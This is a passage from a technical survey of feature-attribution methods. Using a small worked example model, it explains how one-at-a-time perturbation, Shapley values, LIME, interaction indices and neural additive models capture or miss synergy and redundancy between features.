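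Removal experiments on synergy are easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a network trained on gene activity in individual cells. The researchers switched off internal features, rather than inputs, in groups of three from the same biological pathway. Of the 5,000 combined effects measured, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and 0.14% were larger. Once two features were off, switching off the third usually made almost no further difference. The paper attributes this to redundancy and concludes that the network has no gates that require several of these features at once.

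The example model suggests another explanation. Removing x2 and x3 together causes a 3-point drop, less than the 6-point sum of their separate drops, because removing x3 has no further effect once x2 is off. Removing x4 and x5 together causes a 4-point drop, although removing either alone causes none. If the effects are drops in a single output, an AND term makes the joint drop smaller than the sum of the separate drops, and OR redundancy makes it larger. The cell experiment shows that the features' effects overlap, but it doesn't rule out that the network needs them together.

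### Gating

A gate can reduce a feature's score to 0. In the example model, if x3 is 0 and the other features are 1, the logit is 2. Setting x2 to 0 as well leaves the logit at 2, so x2 scores 0. x3 also scores 0 because it is already at its baseline, and so do x4 and x5 because setting either one to 0 still doesn't change the logit while the other is 1. The scores add up to only 1, all from x1, although the logit is 5 points above its baseline value.

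The zero for x2 correctly shows that changing x2 has no effect on this person's prediction while x3 is 0. But a feature can also get a zero because another feature makes up for the change, as x5 does for x4, or because the network doesn't use the feature. If x3 later changes to 1, changing x2 will shift the prediction by 3 points, whereas changing an unused feature will still have no effect.

A nonzero score is easier to interpret. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that when only one input has changed, that input must be responsible for the change in output, "at least at that location in input space". One-at-a-time perturbation is therefore better at showing that a network uses a feature than at showing that it doesn't.

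Changing the starting point, as the Morris method does, can reveal the gate. The score of x2 is 0 when x3 is off and 3 when x3 is on, and the difference is the interaction. An explanation of a single prediction normally uses only one starting point.

### Exclusive-or and the direction of the comparison

Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Neither feature consistently raises or lowers the output, because its effect reverses when the other feature changes. XOR is a common test case for explanation methods.

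Suppose the features are 1 and 0, so the output is 1, and the analyst replaces a hidden feature with 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5. Hiding the first feature makes the output 0 half the time, so the average output falls from 1 to 0.5 and the feature scores 0.5. The second feature also scores 0.5.

If both features start hidden, the average output is 0.5. Revealing that the first is 1 leaves the average at 0.5, because the second is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Revealing only the second doesn't change the average either. Both features therefore score zero when revealed one at a time, even though together they determine the output completely.

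The same calculation for other functions of two features gives the following results. The third column is the difference between the output and its average when both features are hidden.

| Function | Features | Difference to explain | Score of each feature when hidden | Score of each feature when revealed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| OR | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
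| AND | 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| XOR | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two directions agree only for the additive function in the first row, where the scores sum to the difference. Hiding one feature misses OR and overcounts AND and XOR. Revealing one feature overcounts OR, undercounts AND and misses XOR. Whether a method detects or misses an interaction therefore depends on whether it starts with all features visible or all hidden. It also depends on the replacement values. If hidden features are set to 0 instead of drawn at random, revealing one feature alone misses AND completely.

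For XOR-like patterns, hiding a feature of the actual input has a clear advantage over revealing a feature on its own. In one artificial dataset that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used, the class depends on whether the sum of three yes/no features is odd. Revealing one or even two of them leaves the average prediction at 0.5. Hiding one lowers a correct prediction of 1 to 0.5, so each of the three scores 0.5.

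This assumes that the model has learned the pattern. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's logistic regression could not learn it, and their explanation correctly gave the three features almost no influence on that model's prediction.

### An additive model with the same scores

Comparing the sum of the scores with the full difference from the baseline can reveal interactions. It does in the example model, where the two values differ (7 and 8). But the check can miss interactions when overcounted synergy and missed redundancy cancel out.

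Change the weight of the OR term from 4 to 3. The logit at all ones is now 4, which is 7 points above the baseline. The scores are still 1, 3, 3, 0 and 0, and they sum to exactly 7. Now compare this with an additive model that doesn't use x4 or x5 at all:

G = −3 + x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3

The modified example model and the additive model have the same logits at all ones and at the baseline, and the same five scores. An analyst who queried only these seven inputs could not tell them apart, although the modified model contains two interactions and the additive model has none. Turning off x2 and x3 together would distinguish them, because the logit would fall to 1 in the modified model and to −2 in the additive one.

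The scores alone therefore can't show whether x2 has an effect of its own or works only with x3. This difference matters to someone trying to lower the logit. Changing x3 after x2 lowers it by another 3 points in the additive model but has no further effect in the modified example model.

### How much of the input space remains untested

A broader criticism is that one-at-a-time changes never reach combinations in which several inputs change together. Saltelli and Annoni made this argument geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) and hoped it would be a "possibly definitive" case against the practice.

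Imagine three inputs that each range from 0 to 1, so that their combinations fill a cube. Start at the centre and move one input at a time to its minimum or maximum. These moves reach the centres of the six faces but never a corner. All six points lie on the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and this sphere fills about 52% of it. With more inputs, the share shrinks quickly. For ten it is

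π⁵ / (2¹⁰ × 5!) ≈ 0.0025

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, conclude that moving ten factors one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the input space unexplored. According to *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), which applies the argument to a battery model, even this figure overstates how much the method explores. It counts a whole sphere within the input space as explored, but the moves stay on a few lines through the sphere's centre.

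With ten inputs, 99.75% of the combinations lie farther from the centre than any one-at-a-time move can go. If something important happens only when several inputs are extreme, the analyst won't find it. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for certain combinations of inputs. This limit on distance is a stronger objection to one-at-a-time perturbation than the zero volume of its test points, because any finite set of points has zero volume, including a million random ones.

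One-at-a-time scores are exact for additive models with curved shape functions as well as for linear models, so the same article is too strict when it says that the results are good only if the model is linear. For all these models, testing more combinations would add no information. The untested combinations matter only when features interact, and an analyst can't tell from the 99.75% figure how much interaction there is.

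To find out how common one-at-a-time analysis was, Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 of the most cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 fields. In the published abstract, they report that 42% failed the "elementary requirement" to explore the space of the inputs properly. The preprint gives two breakdowns. The first is 42% one-at-a-time and 58% global, and the second is 34% one-at-a-time, 41% global, and 25% with an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The 42% therefore seems to leave out papers whose method the reviewers could not classify. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear, while 61% were clearly nonlinear.

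UABDivulga reports an earlier, much higher estimate that 96% of the analyses published in 2014 had this flaw. That estimate came from searching for the names of known global methods, without reading the papers. Saltelli and colleagues explain that such a search misses simple global methods, such as scatterplots of randomly sampled inputs, and includes papers that use "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else. The review also counted the Morris method as global because, although it changes one input at a time, it does so from many starting points.

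These criticisms apply fully to ranking features across a whole dataset, but less to explaining one prediction. A sensitivity analyst usually doesn't know the true inputs and wants to learn how that uncertainty affects the output, so every plausible combination matters. A bank explaining an applicant's score already knows the applicant's income and debt. The network's response to most other combinations of inputs played no part in that score, and no real person could have many of those combinations.

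But an explanation relative to a baseline has to account for the difference between two inputs, and some of the combinations between them matter. In the example model, one-at-a-time perturbation tests only 6 of the 32 combinations. Two more queries would be enough to correct the misleading scores, one with x2 and x3 both off and one with x4 and x5 both off. An analyst who doesn't know the formula could find both interactions by testing all ten pairs.

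Removing features in pairs can still miss an interaction. If any one of three features is enough to keep the OR term on, removing any two leaves it on, so every pair seems as irrelevant as each feature does alone. Štrumbelj and Kononenko solve this by considering every subset of the features, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

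## Can perturbing several features together recover the interactions?

Testing pairs of features recovers both interactions in the example model. At the all-ones input, their second differences are:

- x2 with x3: 5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 3
- x4 with x5: 5 − 5 − 5 + 1 = −4

The other eight pairs all give 0. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states the general rule that a positive result indicates synergy and a negative one indicates redundancy.

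The rule works here because the baseline is all zeros. Suppose instead that the input has x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, while the baseline has x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. The AND term is on only when x2 takes its actual value and x3 its baseline value, so the second difference is 0 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −3. The AND term still needs both features to be 1, but the result is negative because x3's actual value switches off the effect x2 would have had. A negative second difference can therefore mean either redundancy or gating.

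The number of altered inputs grows quickly with the size of the groups. With one baseline value per feature, the counts are:

| Features | One at a time: p | Pairs: p(p − 1)/2 | All subsets: 2^p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | about 10^30 |

With 100 features, it is still practical to test every pair but not every subset, so methods that account for larger groups have to sample or make assumptions about which groups matter.

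### Averaging over orders

Shapley values use all the subsets but still give one number per feature. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in logit that it causes. In the example model, x2 gets 3 points if x3 is already on and 0 otherwise. Since x3 comes first in half of the 120 possible orders, the average for x2 is 1.5. The feature x4 gets 4 points if it comes before x5 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. The Shapley values of x1 to x5 are therefore

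1 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 2 = 8

They sum to the full difference because the changes do so in every order. Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the average can also run over subsets:

Shapley value of i = Σ [s!(p − s − 1)!/p!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

Here S is a subset of the other features, s is its size, and F(S) is the logit when only the features in S take their actual values.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that this is the same as splitting each interaction equally among its members. So x2 gets half of the 3 points it shares with x3, and x4 gets its own 4 points plus half of −4. They justify the equal split by noting that the interaction would not exist if any member were missing. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, features with identical effects get equal shares, a feature with no effect gets nothing, and the shares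 for the sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each.

When no interaction involves more than two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of its scores from being removed and from being added to the baseline. The removal score includes all of the feature's pair terms and the addition score includes none, so the average includes half of each, as the Shapley value does. For x2 this is (3 + 0)/2, and for x4 it is (0 + 4)/2. Computing these averages for all features takes 2p + 2 predictions, or 12 for the example model. This method fails for larger interactions. If three features share a 3-point AND term, it gives each of them 1.5 points instead of 1.

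When larger interactions are possible, Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the values by sampling:

1. Choose a random order of the features and a random set of background values.
2. Build an input in which the feature of interest and all the features before it in the order have their actual values, and the rest have background values.
3. Build a second input that differs only in giving the feature of interest its background value too.
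4. Record the difference between the two predictions.
5. Repeat, and average the differences.

To be 99% sure that a feature's estimated contribution to a probability is accurate to within 0.01, the analyst needs about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case, however many features there are. In the reported experiments, about a thousand per feature gave reasonably small errors. Interactions are a large part of the reason so many samples are needed. In the example model, every sample for x1 equals 1, so one is enough. The samples for x2 are 0 or 3, so the analyst needs 900 to bring the standard error down to 0.05.

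### Fitting a line to joint perturbations

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, also changes several features at once. It generates many altered versions of the input and queries the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

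LIME's coefficients depend on how far the altered inputs stray from the original. If each feature of the all-ones input stays at 1 with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, a linear fit to the example model with enough samples gives coefficients of 1, 2.7, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.4. The effect of x2 appears only in the 90% of cases where x3 is still on, and the effect of x4 only in the 10% where x5 is off. At a probability of 50%, the coefficients are 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2, the same as the Shapley values. As the probability approaches 100%, the coefficients approach the one-at-a-time scores of 1, 3, 3, 0 and 0. An analyst can therefore make x4 look irrelevant or important by changing this probability.

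SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to machine learning models. One version, KernelSHAP, estimates these values with a linear regression. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), it samples subsets of features, fills in the absent ones with background values, and weights the subsets so that the regression coefficients estimate the Shapley values. The subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the features get the largest weights.

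### What one number per feature still hides

Shapley values include the interactions but don't display them. Compare the example model with this additive one:

H = −3 + x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3 + 2·x4 + 2·x5

The two models have the same logits at all ones and at the baseline, and the same five Shapley values. But turning off x4 lowers the logit by 2 in the additive model and doesn't change it in the example model. Turning off x2 lowers it by 1.5 in the additive model and by 3 in the example model. Someone who takes "x4 contributes 2 points" to mean that turning off x4 will lower the logit by 2 will be wrong about the example model.

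Exclusive-or is a more extreme case. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) applies Integrated Gradients to a network that computes exclusive-or. This method adds up the derivatives along a straight path from the baseline to the input. With an all-zeros baseline, both features get zero contribution when both are on, just as they do at the baseline, even though turning off either one would change the output from 0 to 1. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) concludes more generally that individual Shapley values can't identify synergy or redundancy.

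### Measuring interactions across a dataset

Variance-based sensitivity analysis gives each feature a first-order effect and a total effect. The first-order effect is the share of the output's variance that the feature explains by itself, averaged over the other features. The total effect adds every interaction that involves the feature. In the example model, if all 32 inputs are equally likely, the first-order and total effects are both 5% for x1, 11% and 23% for x2, and 20% and 41% for x4. The gap for x2 shows that it interacts with at least one other feature, but not which one, or whether the interaction is synergy or redundancy. The method works for any model, though the standard version assumes independent features. With p features and N random starting rows, it needs N(p + 2) predictions, or 22,000 for 20 features and 1,000 rows.

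The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, does identify the partner. It uses partial dependence, the average output when the analyst fixes one or two features and lets the others vary as they do in the data. After centering these averages at zero, the squared statistic is

H² = Σ [PD(j, k) − PD(j) − PD(k)]² / Σ PD(j, k)²

H² is the share of a pair's joint effect that an additive model can't explain. In the example model, it is 1/3 for both x2 with x3 and x4 with x5. H² doesn't distinguish a 3-point synergy from a 4-point redundancy because it has no sign and measures each interaction relative to the pair's own effect.

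That relative scale also causes false alarms. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) warns that when two features are irrelevant, the numerator and denominator are both tiny, so H can be large by accident, and that no critical values exist for deciding when H is large enough. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) adds that H relies on the same unrealistic inputs as partial dependence. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* notes that computing H for a pair of features can require 2n² predictions for n rows of data, or 2 million for 1,000 rows. Sampling fewer rows makes H unstable.

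A single number for a pair also doesn't show where in the features' ranges they interact. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) divides each feature's range into bins and fits an additive model with pairwise terms to the trained network's outputs. This gives a table for each pair, which the analyst can plot as a heat map of where the network departs from additivity. On tabular regression tasks with a small to moderate number of features, ORACLE recovered known interactions more accurately than sampled Shapley methods. Interactions among three or more features remain in the fitted model's residual.

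### Measuring interactions in one prediction

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of a pair's second difference over the possible settings of the other features. Each setting's weight is the probability that exactly the features that are on come before the pair when the pair, treated as one unit, and the other features are put in random order. In the example model, each pair's second difference is the same in every setting, so the index is 3 for x2 with x3 and −4 for x4 with x5.

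The index can overcount interactions among larger groups. If three features share a 3-point AND term, it gives each pair 1.5 points, because the third feature comes before the pair half the time. The three pairs then sum to 4.5 points for a 3-point effect. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object to this amplification and propose an index whose values sum to the full difference from the baseline. When limited to pairs, their index gives each single feature its effect when added to the baseline alone. Each pair gets its second difference, measured with the features that come before both members already added and averaged over random orders. In the example model, the features get 1, 0, 0, 4 and 4 and the two pairs get 3 and −4, which sum to 8. Each pair in the three-way AND gets 1 point instead of 1.5.

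Those pair values are still hard to interpret, because nothing marks them as parts of a three-way effect. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) report that for a three-way exclusive-or, the Shapley-Taylor index is zero for every pair, while the Shapley interaction index spreads the three-way effect over the pairs. The Shapley-Taylor values are zero only if the index includes a separate term for the triple. If it stops at pairs, the definition by Dhamdhere and colleagues also assigns the three-way effect to the pairs. An explanation with a term for every possible group avoids this problem, but for 20 features it has more than a million terms.

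Integrated Hessians, from Janizek and colleagues, uses derivatives instead of replacing features. It applies Integrated Gradients to its own output to measure how much feature j affects the contribution of feature i. This requires a differentiable model, and it fails on an ordinary ReLU network, which is made of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network.

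The Integrated Hessians terms sum to the output's difference from the baseline, but they don't match second differences. Suppose a network computes the AND term as 3·x2·x3. Integrated Hessians assigns 0.75 to x2 alone, 0.75 to x3 alone, and 0.75 to the pair in each direction. Half of the 3 points therefore appear as main effects, although neither feature affects the output without the other.

The Archipelago method of Tsang and colleagues keeps two questions apart: whether features interact, and how much they contribute as a group. To find interacting pairs, it squares the second difference at the actual input and again at the baseline, and averages the two. The second starting point catches interactions such as a three-way OR, which removing pairs from the actual input misses. The method then merges overlapping pairs into groups and scores each group by switching it on at the baseline:

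contribution of a group = F(only the group on) − F(baseline)

In the example model, this gives 1 for x1, 3 for x2 with x3, and 4 for x4 with x5, which are the three terms in the formula. For 20 features, it takes 422 predictions with one baseline. Archipelago works with any model, but it assumes that no interaction among more than three features depends on a mixture of actual and baseline values. Also, if x1 interacts with x2, x2 with x3, and so on, Archipelago merges all the features into one group. That group's contribution is the full difference, so the result doesn't separate the contributions of different features.

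The methods give very different numbers for the same two interactions:

| Method | x2 with x3 | x4 with x5 | Covers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total minus first-order effect | 0.11 | 0.20 | Dataset | Any |
| H-statistic | 0.58 | 0.58 | Dataset | Any |
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | −4 | One prediction | Any |
| Integrated Hessians, both directions | 1.5* | −2* | One prediction | Differentiable |
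| Archipelago group contribution | 3 | 4 | One prediction | Any |

*If the network computes AND as x2·x3 and OR as x4 + x5 − x4·x5.

### Labeling how a feature acts

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, addresses the ambiguity of negative interactions. For each feature, the method compares four inputs: the actual one, the actual one with that feature replaced, a background row, and the background row with only that feature taken from the actual input. These give three effects:

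- Standalone effect: the change when the feature enters the background row.
- In-context effect: the change when the feature returns to the rest of the actual input.
- Effect of the remaining features: the change from the background row when all the other features take their actual values.

The in-context effect minus the standalone effect is the feature's interaction with everything else. Oh averages the effects over many background rows and assigns one of six labels:

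| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inactive | Both the standalone and in-context effects are negligible |
| Standalone | The two effects are nearly equal |
| Reversed | They have opposite signs |
| Amplified | The in-context effect is larger |
| Redundant | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features reproduce at least half of the loss |
| Gated | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features do not reproduce the loss |

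At the all-ones input with an all-zeros background, x1 raises the logit by 1 both alone and with the other features present, so it is standalone. x2 adds 0 alone and 3 with the others, so it is amplified. x4 adds 4 alone and 0 with the others, which raise the logit by 8 without it, so it is redundant. One-at-a-time perturbation gives the same scores from its two starting points. The method is informative because it keeps the two scores separate, whereas a Shapley value combines them.

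However, the redundancy rule can go wrong because it counts the effects of all the other features, including unrelated ones. In the gated case, where x3 is 0 in the input and 1 in the background, x2 has a standalone effect of 3 and an in-context effect of 0. If x1, x4 and x5 are 1 in the input and 0 in the background, the remaining features raise the logit by 5. The rule therefore labels x2 redundant, even though x1 and the OR term have nothing to do with the drop in x2's effect.

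Oh tested the method on artificial data with known interactions, using random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. The first test measured precision, the proportion of the highest-scoring pairs that were true interactions. Precision was 0.86–0.91 for Oh's method and 0.91–0.95 for dedicated Shapley-based indices, with the widest gap for the neural networks (0.86 against 0.95). The H-statistic, averaged over whole datasets, ranked the pairs perfectly for the random forests but had a precision of only 0.15 for the neural networks.

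The second test was whether the methods could tell how a feature acts. Suppose two features are each equally likely to be high or low in the background. An OR function with both features high and an AND function with one high and one low have the same pairwise interaction:

- OR: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25
- AND: 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

In the first case, the features substitute for each other (redundancy), and in the second, one feature switches off the other (gating). Labels based on a feature's own effect and its interaction value were never right for either. Oh's labels were right for 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones. But applying the same rules to Shapley quantities, including the total contribution of the other features, worked about as well, with an overall accuracy of 0.88–0.91, against 0.86–0.88 for Oh's procedure. The improvement therefore comes from checking what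 the other features do, and an analyst who already has Shapley interaction values can get it without Oh's procedure.

The third test used random forests trained on four real datasets of insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle rentals. Oh looked at cases where a feature had a clear label in a single prediction, and paired cases whose SHAP values had the same sign and were within 10% of each other. The labels differed in 45–57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but its effect was standalone for one and amplified for the other. Only 812 of 3,360 cases had labels clear enough to include, so the percentages don't describe features in general. Oh did not repeat this test with neural networks.

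A domain expert can check the labels in the insurance model. Smoking raised the predicted charges of all smokers, but other features amplified the effect for those with a body mass index of 30 or more and weakened it for those below. A full explanation takes about 3np + n predictions for p features and n background rows, or 6,100 for 20 features and 100 rows. The labels depend on what counts as a negligible effect. On fitted models, 95% of the labels matched those for the true function with the default threshold of 10% of the output's standard deviation, but only 60–70% did with a threshold of 1%.

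### What additive contributions can't establish

Even without interactions, a feature's correct contribution may not show how a small change in that feature would affect the output. Suppose that in two additive models, raising income from a baseline of €20,000 to an applicant's €30,000 adds 2 to the logit for approval. Income contributes +2 in both, but around €30,000 the first model's curve rises and the second's falls, so a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

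Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method that is complete, meaning that the contributions sum to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that each feature in an additive model gets the contribution of its own shape function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any two ways a model might behave near the input, such as rising or falling, a model of either kind can produce any given contribution, because it can bend farther from the input to produce the required total. A test that uses only the contributions and correctly detects rising models at least 80% of the time must therefore give a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some falling models, which is no better than ignoring the contributions and guessing "rising" at random 80% of the time.

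The proof requires continuous features, a baseline that extends outside the neighborhood, and a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size. It doesn't cover linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere, or the yes/no features of the example model.

To test whether real networks behave like the worst-case theorem's counterexamples, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the contributions could be used to tell if slightly raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain derivatives and LIME sometimes did much better because they measure the network's behavior near the input, but they also failed in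 many cases.

These results undermine a common use of Shapley values, though not their validity as a division of the difference between an input and a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The exclusive-or example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow.

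Their alternative is to decide on the question and query the model directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, sample values near the actual one and see whether the output moves. If the analyst knows a limit L on how steep the model can be, n random queries detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

and never raise a false alarm. For a steepness limit of 1, an output change of 0.01 and an input range of 0.05, five queries detect an effect of one feature 92% of the time. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%, because the effect may appear only in a small region where all ten have particular values. Narrow questions are much cheaper. In the example model, one query is enough to find out what changing x4 alone would do, and one more covers changing x4 and x5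 together.

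## How does a network expose each feature's contribution from the inside?

Every method described so far queries a finished network from outside. A designer can instead force the network to compute a separate quantity for each feature before making its prediction. There are three main ways to do this. An additive network gives each feature its own subnetwork and adds up the outputs. A network with input-dependent weights produces a new linear model for each input. A selector network hides some of the features before a second network makes the prediction.

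### Additive networks

The logit of an additive network is

F(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

where β is a constant and each f is a small neural network with one input and one output. Nobody needs to understand the weights inside a subnetwork. Feeding it a range of values and plotting the outputs gives the feature's shape function.

Potts proposed this design in 1999 under the name "generalized additive neural network". De Waal, du Toit and de la Rey (2017), in *A Flexible Generalized Link Function for Credit Scoring*, give Potts's formula for one feature, which is a straight line plus a few S-shaped steps:

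f(x) = w0·x + w1·tanh(a1 + b1·x) + … + wh·tanh(ah + bh·x)

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the weights set the position, steepness and height of each step. If no feature has any steps, the model is ordinary logistic regression. Analysts originally had to study plots and choose the number of steps for each feature by hand. De Waal and colleagues replaced this with an automated search, which they applied to 5,960 home-equity loans, about 20% of which ended in default or serious delinquency. The best model dropped three of the 12 features (including the borrower's occupation), used straight lines for three and used one step for each of the other six.

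De Waal and colleagues also replaced the sigmoid with a learned output curve. This reduced the error rate from 16.0% to 12.5%, but the sum no longer equals the log-odds. Features that add up on the learned scale can interact on the logit scale, so a contribution no longer multiplies the odds by a fixed amount.

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) used deep subnetworks in *Neural Additive Models* and trained them all together. For each batch of training rows, the network adds the subnetworks' outputs to the constant, applies the sigmoid and compares the probability with the true class. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule layer by layer to calculate how to change the weights in every subnetwork to reduce the error. Since the subnetworks' outputs are combined only in the final sum, training can't create an interaction on the logit scale.

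Real shape functions may contain sharp jumps, which ordinary ReLU networks tend to smooth out. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a unit whose slope is e^w instead of w, so a modest change in the weight can make the slope very steep. Networks with these units fit jagged data much better, but they need strong safeguards against fitting noise. On intensive-care records, their curves were jumpier than those of networks with standard units, but both kinds of network predicted deaths about equally well. Each set of curves describes its own network exactly, so the data alone can't show which jumps are real.

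Another way to train an additive network is one subnetwork at a time. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo (2025), in *neuralGAM*, do this with backfitting, an older statistical procedure:

1. Subtract the constant and all the other features' curves from the target.
2. Train one feature's subnetwork on what remains.
3. Shift its curve so that it averages zero over the training data.
4. Move on to the next feature, and keep cycling until the curves stop changing.

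For classification, an outer loop converts the yes/no labels into targets on the logit scale, using the current predictions.

### An additive fit to the example model

Suppose an analyst fits an additive model to the example model's logit by least squares, using all 32 inputs equally. The best fit is

A = −2.75 + x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3 + 2·x4 + 2·x5

The weights equal the Shapley values for the all-ones input, as they do in LIME's fit when each feature has a 50% chance of staying on. The fit has to average the effects of x2 and x4 over the cases where the features they interact with are on and off.

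The fit is easy to read and captures 68% of the variance in the logit. The remaining 32% comes from the two interactions. When only x4 is on, the fit gives −2.75 + 2 = −0.75, but the true logit is 1. The fit's probability is therefore 0.32 instead of 0.73, and it predicts the wrong class. The same happens when only x5 is on. The fit predicts the right class for the other 30 inputs, if a logit of exactly 0 counts as a yes.

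Training on class labels would give somewhat different weights. Raising the weights of x4 and x5 to 4 and setting the constant to −3 lets an additive model classify all 32 inputs correctly, but its logit at all ones is then 9 instead of 5. No additive network can match all 32 logits, however deep its subnetworks, because its second differences are always zero.

The contributions still show exactly how the additive model computes its output. For a person with only x4, they correctly explain how the model reached −0.75, but the prediction is wrong. One-at-a-time perturbation explains an unrestricted network, whose prediction may be right even when the explanation is incomplete.

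### Centring, and why three methods agree

The equation for an additive network doesn't fix the height of each curve. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo point out that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Without a rule for setting the heights, the same income could have a contribution of 2 or 200 in the same network. The usual rule is to shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and to add the amount subtracted to the network's constant term.

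If all 32 inputs are equally common, centring changes the contribution of x4 in the fitted model from 0 or 2 to −1 or +1. The constant becomes the average logit, 1.25. Agarwal and colleagues read positive contributions as raising the probability above its baseline and negative ones as lowering it. The baseline logit of 1.25 corresponds to a probability of 0.78, which is higher than the fitted model's average probability of 0.69.

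Centred contributions equal the values that perturbation gives with a matching baseline. In an additive model, moving a feature from its baseline to its actual value changes the logit by f_i(x_i) − f_i(b_i), whatever the other features are. One-at-a-time perturbation measures this difference directly. The Shapley value averages it over the orders in which features can be changed, and gives the same result because the difference is the same in every order. If the analyst draws replacements at random from the feature's column in the training data, f_i(b_i) averages zero because of the centring, so the average difference is the built-in contribution, f_i(x_i).

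For x4 = 1 in the fitted model, all three methods give +1 with random draws and +2 with a baseline of zero. An analyst can use a different baseline by subtracting the curve's height at that baseline, without perturbing anything.

The agreement holds only for the logit and for replacement values chosen without regard to the other features. Even then, if the curve bends, replacing a feature with its mean gives a different result from replacing it with random draws, because the curve's height at the average age differs from its average height over all ages.

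### Reading the curves

Agarwal and colleagues overlay the curves from several separately trained networks and shade each region by how much data it contains. A curve's shape is uncertain where the networks disagree, usually because there are few data points there. To explain a single prediction, a reader can read each feature's contribution off its curve. In their credit-score example, a long credit history helped raise one applicant's score, while frequent use of credit and heavy instalment debt lowered another's.

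For California house prices, the curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. An additive network gives a house at San Francisco's longitude the same bonus whether it is in the city or 300 km to the north. The latitude curve can offset that bonus for the northern house only by lowering the predicted price of every house at its latitude. This may be why the additive network's typical error was 0.562, higher than the unrestricted network's 0.492, though lower than linear regression's 0.728. On the intensive-care data, the additive network scored 0.830 and the unrestricted one 0.832, where 1 is a perfect score. Some additive networks include terms for pairs of features to recover accuracy lost this way.

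With more than two classes, the network has a separate set of curves for each class. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) write the logit for each class as its own constant plus its own function of each feature. Only the differences between the classes' logits affect the probabilities, so a positive contribution to one class's logit doesn't necessarily make that class more likely. For example, if income adds 1 to the logit for class A and 3 to the logit for class B, it makes A less likely relative to B.

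Bassan and colleagues use additivity to find the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever the other features do within a given range. This is usually impractical for ordinary networks because, in the worst case, the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of features, and each check is itself hard. In an additive network, they can calculate the most harm each feature could do to the prediction separately, sort the features by that amount, and search the sorted list. The number of checks on the whole network then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

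In the fitted model at the all-ones input, no single feature guarantees a positive logit, since even x4 or x5 alone guarantees a logit of only −0.75. Some pairs are enough, such as x2 and x4, or x4 and x5, which guarantee a logit of at least 1.25 when kept on together. In the example model, x4 alone is enough, because it guarantees a logit of at least 1. A guarantee about an additive network therefore doesn't carry over to an unrestricted network that it imitates. Bassan and colleagues warn against judging a curve from a sample of points, since a narrow dip between two of them can change the class.

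### Weights that depend on the input

The second design keeps the form of a linear model but lets the weights vary:

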